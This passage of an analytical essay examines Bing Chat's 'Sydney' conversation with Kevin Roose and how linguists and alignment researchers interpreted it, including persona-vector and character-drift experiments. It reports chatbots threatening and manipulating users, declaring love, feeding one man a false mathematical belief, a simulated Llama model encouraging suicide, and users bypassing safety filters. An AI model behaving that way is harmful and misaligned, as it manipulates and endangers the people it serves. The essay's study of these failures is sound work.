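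The octopus has learned which words tend to follow which. According to Bender, it hasn't learned what any of them mean, because meaning requires a connection between words and things in the world. A supplies the meaning herself until the bear turns up. Bender and three co-authors called such a system a "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper (stochastic means governed by chance). It works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", using information about how they usually combine but "without any reference to meaning". On this account, the octopus might send a message like "I'm in love with you". People have written those words many times, so a model can produce them at a plausible moment, and the reader supplies the meaning.

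Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects this account of meaning. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world was a "narrow position", though not a completely invalid one. He prefers to define a word's meaning by the contexts in which it appears, and a model that has processed billions of words has learned a great deal about those contexts. Manning admitted that his case "isn't a very formal argument", and when Weil asked him to define meaning, he said he found it difficult. Weil also pointed out that he is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, which is relevant to his arguments against slowing the technology down but has little to do with semantics.

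The octopus story has proved a poor forecast of what language models would be unable to do. The octopus could learn only from two people's messages, but a language model is trained on many accounts of bears and will usually give A some usable advice. Bing Chat had no physical experience of rakes, but it used a web search to give Roose sensible advice on choosing one.

Bender's point about Sydney holds even if Manning is correct and the model in some sense knew what "love" means. It could still use the word without loving anyone, as novelists often do. The octopus example shows that fluent, well-timed sentences are poor evidence of feelings, because a system that only predicted text would produce them too. This doesn't prove that chatbots have no feelings, and Vincent overreached when he wrote that we "know for certain" that they are not sentient, but nothing in Roose's transcript is a reason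 to think they are.

In the remarks Weil quoted, Bender doesn't accuse Roose of shielding Microsoft, and Roose didn't entirely excuse the company. He interviewed its chief technology officer and declared the product unfit for human contact. But he showed little curiosity about why a search engine talked like that. "Sydney overuses emojis, for reasons I don't understand", he wrote, as though the habit were Sydney's own. In his account of the interview, he doesn't mention emojis or Microsoft's decision to let a search engine chat about its feelings.

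Sharon Goldman, a reporter for VentureBeat, observed that the chatbot had a name, ended its responses with emojis and referred to itself in the first person. She wondered whether anthropomorphism was simply "a human default". Telling people to avoid it seemed to her like telling them not to ask a dog "Who's a good boy?" She had caught herself saying "Poor Bing!" because the chatbot couldn't remember her husband.

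Goldman's point excuses much of Roose's reaction, but it makes Microsoft look worse. The name "Sydney" is a partial exception, because Microsoft had instructed the chatbot not to disclose it. But the chatbot used emojis and the first person in its first reply to Roose, before he had asked it anything personal. It said "Hello, this is Bing", followed by a sentence beginning "I am" and a smiling face. Soon afterwards it told him that it felt good about its rules.

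A chatbot built on similar technology could answer differently from Sydney. In May 2023, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, about its use of "I" (*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). It replied that the word was "a linguistic convention" and not a sign of consciousness. They attributed such answers to OpenAI's fine-tuning. A chatbot's talk about its feelings therefore results at least partly from its developers' choices, and Roose could have asked about those choices in a column so concerned with Sydney's moods.

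### Describing a character without implying a mind

Shanahan and his co-authors wanted a way to describe chatbots in ordinary words like "wants" and "believes" without suggesting that they are like people. They propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a role that can change as the conversation goes on, much as in McGregor's comparison with improvised theatre. They cite Roose's transcript among the reports of strange behaviour from Bing. They point out that the love triangle is a familiar plot, so with suitable prompting a chatbot will begin to play the rejected lover.

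Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how a language model differs from an actor, who usually settles on a part beforehand. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, then names something that fits them all, without having chosen an object at the start. If the player regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may well name a different object.

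When the chatbot asked whether it could tell Roose a secret, it probably didn't have one ready, and a second run of the same conversation might have produced a different secret. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying model has no "true authentic voice". If so, Sydney and Bing's search assistant were both roles, and Roose hadn't uncovered a real self behind Bing. However, they developed this account for models without fine-tuning and thought it unclear how well it holds for fine-tuned models, which include most commercial chatbots.

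The idea of role-play also reveals a gap in Bender's two options, because software can do harm without an agent inside it. Shanahan and colleagues remark that a user tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would get little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. Roine and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which ChatGPT spent three weeks persuading Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical framework. One can find this alarming without believing that ChatGPT is malevolent. Roose's fear that chatbots would learn to influence people also didn't depend on Sydney having a mind, and he could have argued for it without writing as if Sydney had one.

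For example, Roose wrote, "As we got to know each other, Sydney told me about its dark fantasies." He could have written, "When I asked the chatbot to imagine a dark side of itself and list the destructive acts it might enjoy, it wrote about hacking into websites and spreading misinformation." The new sentence is just as disturbing without the word "fantasies", and readers can see from it that Roose asked for the list, which they can't tell from the original.

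Shanahan and colleagues concede that replacing everyday words with scientifically precise ones often makes for clumsy prose, and a whole column written that way would be hard to read. Schmidt's easier solution was to treat chatbots as fictional characters. Borrowing an example from Ted Underwood, he wrote that strictly speaking Mr Darcy never proposed to anyone, because Jane Austen just arranged some words on a page. Yet people can say that Darcy proposed without confusing anybody.

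That works for Darcy because everyone knows *Pride and Prejudice* is a novel. Many *Times* readers in February 2023 had never used a chatbot, so Roose needed to tell them what Sydney was before he quoted it. He called it a "persona", which was close, but he never explained that a language model makes up a persona as it goes along. His plainest statement that Sydney wasn't sentient came in the second-to-last paragraph. If he had put that statement before the first declaration of love, he could have kept most of the verbs he used for Sydney.

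## Why do alignment researchers cite Sydney, and is it a good example?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some were discussing Sydney before Roose's column came out. On 15 February 2023, the day before, the researcher Evan Hubinger posted *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong, a forum where people in the field often publish. He had collected screenshots from other users, including the threat to Marvin von Hagen and the *Avatar* quarrel, but not Roose's conversation. One user had removed a mention of the chatbot from a text before asking Bing to translate it, but Bing traced the text to its source and replied as if offended.

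Hubinger was surprised at how bad the chatbot's fine-tuning seemed, because many of its failures looked new, or worse than ChatGPT's. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat ran on a larger model, and that this kind of behaviour is harder to remove from larger models.

Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup, *AI #1*, repeated many of Hubinger's examples and added Roose's conversation under the heading "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". Mowshowitz thought the speech about wanting to be free was a good answer to a question about a shadow self. When Sydney told Roose to go away, Roose asked some easy questions to get it talking again, which Mowshowitz said is how reporters get information out of people. But Mowshowitz praised the *Times* for printing the whole transcript, and directed most of his criticism at Microsoft for releasing something "so clearly not ready for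 prime time".

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, gave the most alarming assessment, telling TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot" and "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". In his view, training a chatbot to be polite only puts a smiling mask on something alien, and an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. The TIME article was mainly about Sydney's threats against von Hagen and the philosopher Seth Lazar, and mentioned Roose in only part of a sentence.

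Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more cautious. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was a first sign of the dangers he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no". He mentioned the threats and the declaration of love, but thought the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that it posed no risk of global catastrophe. He was disturbed, though, that nobody could clearly explain its behaviour. He wrote that companies were spending huge sums to train these systems without knowing what they had made.

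Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, relied on Roose's conversation far more than the others did. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that language models "may be forming their own objectives" (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). People usually write with a goal, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them. A model that learns to imitate their writing may pick up the goals too, as "modes" that something in a conversation can switch on. Russell thought Roose had somehow activated the "marry me" goal, and he quoted several of Sydney's declarations.

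This could explain why Sydney kept returning to love, but we can't tell from the transcript whether the model was choosing words that would win Roose over or just continuing a story about a lovesick machine. I'd expect a system that was trying to win him over to change its approach once he said he was uncomfortable, but Sydney mostly repeated itself.

Russell also listed garden rakes among the topics that failed to distract Sydney, but did not mention that Roose had then invited it to choose another subject.

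By 2025, researchers were using Sydney as a familiar example that they could describe in one sentence. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of a paper on controlling the character of language models, says that Sydney "declared love for users and made threats of blackmail". Those sound like Roose's and Lazar's encounters, though it names neither man. It cites Sydney alongside Grok, the xAI chatbot that sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a short time, as examples of how a model's personality can change unexpectedly.

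### Why did Sydney behave like that?

Microsoft blamed long conversations, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the *Avatar* quarrel began almost at once.

The most detailed theory came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who guessed in a comment under Hubinger's post that Bing Chat was a GPT-4 model Microsoft had prepared in a hurry, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. ChatGPT had gone through this stage after learning to predict text and then to imitate sample conversations. People ranked its answers, and further training pushed it towards the kind they preferred.

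A model that has only imitated conversations can continue a normal one but has not learned to recover from a strange one, so one odd reply leads to another. Gwern wrote that ChatGPT tended to return to normal, while Sydney got steadily wilder. The theory would also explain Sydney's repetitive sentences, which human reviewers would probably have marked down.

Gwern was right that Sydney ran on GPT-4. The evidence that its training skipped a stage is good but less direct. Gwern found no sign of that stage in a Microsoft presentation on how the company had trained Sydney, and OpenAI's reported warning also suggests it was missing. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz thought the missing stage was the most likely explanation.

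If Gwern was right that Sydney's behaviour came from skipping a known remedy, then it doesn't show that the remedy fails on larger models, and Hubinger's scary hypothesis loses much of its support. ChatGPT's dry answer about its use of the word "I" also came from GPT-4, so a GPT-4 chatbot could be trained to be much duller than Sydney.

Karnofsky suggested that Sydney was acting out a familiar story. This is plausible, but ChatGPT had presumably learned from many of the same stories, so they can't explain why Bing behaved so much worse. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had also trained Bing on conversations from its older chatbots, which might explain the emojis and the teenage manner, but Microsoft hasn't published the data needed to check this.

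Gwern also suggested that reports of Bing Chat's outbursts could lead to more outbursts, because it could find news about itself. This fits von Hagen's case well but Roose's less well, since most of the earlier publicity was about secret rules and hostility, not love.

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) attributes Sydney's behavior to a mixture of long, strange hidden instructions, imperfect training and a badly chosen sampling method (the procedure for picking each word from the likely candidates). The paper doesn't test this. The hidden instructions are public, but outsiders can no longer test the explanation properly because the versions of the model that produced Sydney are unavailable.

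### Experiments on other models

Researchers can still study how other models change character. For *Persona vectors*, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with two small open models. The team gave an automated system the name and description of a trait, such as "evil". The system wrote prompts that drew out evil replies and others that drew out harmless ones, then compared the network's internal activity in the two cases. The difference is the persona vector for evil.

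When the team added that pattern to the model's activity, the model began to write about unethical acts, so the pattern was more than a by-product of evil replies. The pattern also tended to appear before an evil reply, so developers could use it as a warning.

The most useful result concerned training data that gives a model bad traits. Subtracting the vector after training removed the traits but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, worked better. Fitting the data then didn't require changing the model's own character, and the model kept almost all of its ability.

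*The Assistant Axis* (2026) is more relevant to Roose's conversation, although Anthropic's summary of it doesn't mention Sydney. The researchers had three larger open models play 275 characters, including an editor and a ghost, and recorded the activity inside each network. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The team then simulated thousands of conversations and measured how far each model drifted from that assistant.

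The models barely drifted in conversations about coding, but they drifted when users confided in them as they might in a therapist, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, as Roose did for much of his first hour. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Meta's Llama 3.3 gradually took on the role of a romantic companion and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. Anthropic reports that keeping the model's activity within its normal range prevented this.

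These were different models and the users were simulated, so the results can't establish what happened inside Bing. They do suggest that Microsoft's explanation left out an important factor, the subject of the conversation. A long conversation about the chatbot's hidden self may be riskier than a long one about code.

### Do the lessons follow?

Writers on alignment commonly draw three lessons from Sydney:

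- Developers can't reliably give a model the character they want.
- Competition pushes companies to release models too early.
- Limits on how people use a model can hide a fault without curing it.

Sydney is weak evidence for the first claim, because Microsoft probably hadn't used the best training methods of the time. The drift experiments are better evidence, because those models drifted even after their developers' full training. Anthropic, which sells its own chatbot, admits that shaping a model's character is "more of an art than a science".

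Most of the evidence for the second lesson comes from outside the transcript. OpenAI's reported warning suggests that Microsoft knew the risk and went ahead, and Google was about to launch a rival. But Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney for years, and Gwern conceded that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had seen the new model in the summer of 2022, which would have left about six months to prepare it. Microsoft probably rushed the new model into an old product, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the rush was due to Google.

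Sydney supports the third lesson best. Capping the length of conversations did not change the model itself. In February 2024 users were again getting threats from the same product, by then called Copilot, and Microsoft replied that those users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. Karnofsky had expected Microsoft to make the chatbot less weird, and worried that this "might even provide false reassurance". But Microsoft had greatly relaxed the cap by February 2024, so it may also have fixed part of the underlying problem.

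### The case against the example

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that most of Hubinger's examples weren't really misalignment. In a comment that *AI #1* quotes, he argued that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any plan to kill anyone, and that Sydney was just making a show of being dangerous. In his view, a truly misaligned reply would cause serious harm, or the model would have optimised it to do so.

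The dispute is partly about what "misaligned" means. If it means behaving in ways the developers didn't intend and would reject, a search engine that insults its users obviously qualifies, and Hubinger's title is accurate. But Leahy's prediction of existential danger needs more evidence than that, and Wentworth is right that threatening words don't provide it. The chatbot didn't hack anything or contact anyone in Roose's conversation. However, Roose's reassurance that Bing could "only talk about" destructive acts doesn't apply to the AI agents of 2026, which can run code and use other software.

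The transcript also can't show how often Bing Chat behaved like this, because it records one conversation with a user who was looking for the chatbot's limits. Hubinger's collection doesn't help much, because people are more likely to post screenshots of threats than of ordinary searches. Microsoft described a handful of cases among a million testers, but that is no better as an estimate, since most of those testers never had a two-hour conversation about the chatbot's feelings.

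Sydney also didn't show a stable goal. It pressed Roose to love it but told von Hagen to leave its rules alone, and each new session started afresh. Russell's theory allows for this, because he expected models to pick up inconsistent goals from different writers. But alignment researchers worry most about a system that has the same goal in many situations and acts on it, and Sydney isn't an example of that.

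Gwern later criticised the idea of a warning shot, which he called "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people who already worry about AI will see one in Sydney, and everyone else will see a minor bug that Microsoft patched.

### The chatbots that disliked Roose

For months after the column, readers sent Roose screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile to him. A response from Google's Gemini included the claim that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (August 2024) describes his efforts to improve his reputation with chatbots. The article may have been part of that effort, since it assures AI systems that he means them no harm.

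Roose's explanation was that AI companies had trained their models on articles and posts about Sydney, and the models had learned to connect his name with its downfall. "In other words, they saw me as a threat", he wrote, in a passage that Longreads reprinted. His most striking evidence came from a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing. When a user asked how it felt about Roose "these days", it produced a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

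The rant seems to be one that a Twitter user had posted that month to show that Llama could imitate Sydney. If so, it is good evidence that Llama had learned about Sydney from its training data, but not that Llama disliked Roose when speaking as itself. Gwern had predicted such learning in February 2023, when he wrote that every article and tweet about Sydney would help future models reproduce it.

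Milička and Bednářová tested this more systematically. They had 12 models write fables about animals, sometimes with no instructions beyond "You are Sydney". They found Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases even in recent models, but they illustrate it with a single passage and haven't yet measured how common it is. When they gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet Bing's original instructions, it replied that it was Claude but still wrote the fable.

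A model can learn to imitate Sydney without becoming more like Sydney in general. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, looked for the more general change by training models from scratch and asking them to choose between a good and a bad action in a series of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 31 per cent when they removed most discussion of AI from the training text, and rose to 51 per cent when they added millions of invented documents about misbehaving AIs.

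But the added documents made no difference on a second set of questions. After the usual assistant training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one that wasn't. The documents also made up about 1 per cent of the training data, which must be far more than the share about Sydney in any real model's training data. So later models probably learned who Sydney was from the coverage, but there is little reason to think it made them hostile.

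The web developer Baldur Bjarnason explained the insults more simply, by saying that people on the internet often say they hate Kevin Roose. That is too simple, since a model doesn't just repeat the most common opinion, but he was right that the insults needn't reflect a grudge.

Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, interpret the case as gossip, which they define as telling someone something "juicy" about an absent third person. Juicy information isn't common knowledge and usually suggests bad behaviour. They don't think chatbots are conscious or have motives, but they say a chatbot that lists Roose's jobs and then questions his ethics is doing what a gossip does, and people may believe it. They also think chatbots gossip to one another, because one model's output can end up in another's training data.

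The idea that chatbots can unintentionally damage someone's reputation is sensible, but the paper is wrong about where the insults could have come from. Krueger and Osler write that only bots, not people, were accusing Roose of manipulating Sydney or of sensationalism. But Mike Solana had called the column dishonest within days, Mowshowitz had put "Lies and Manipulates Source" in a heading, and Sydney had called Roose "pushy or manipulative" in a transcript that the *Times* published.
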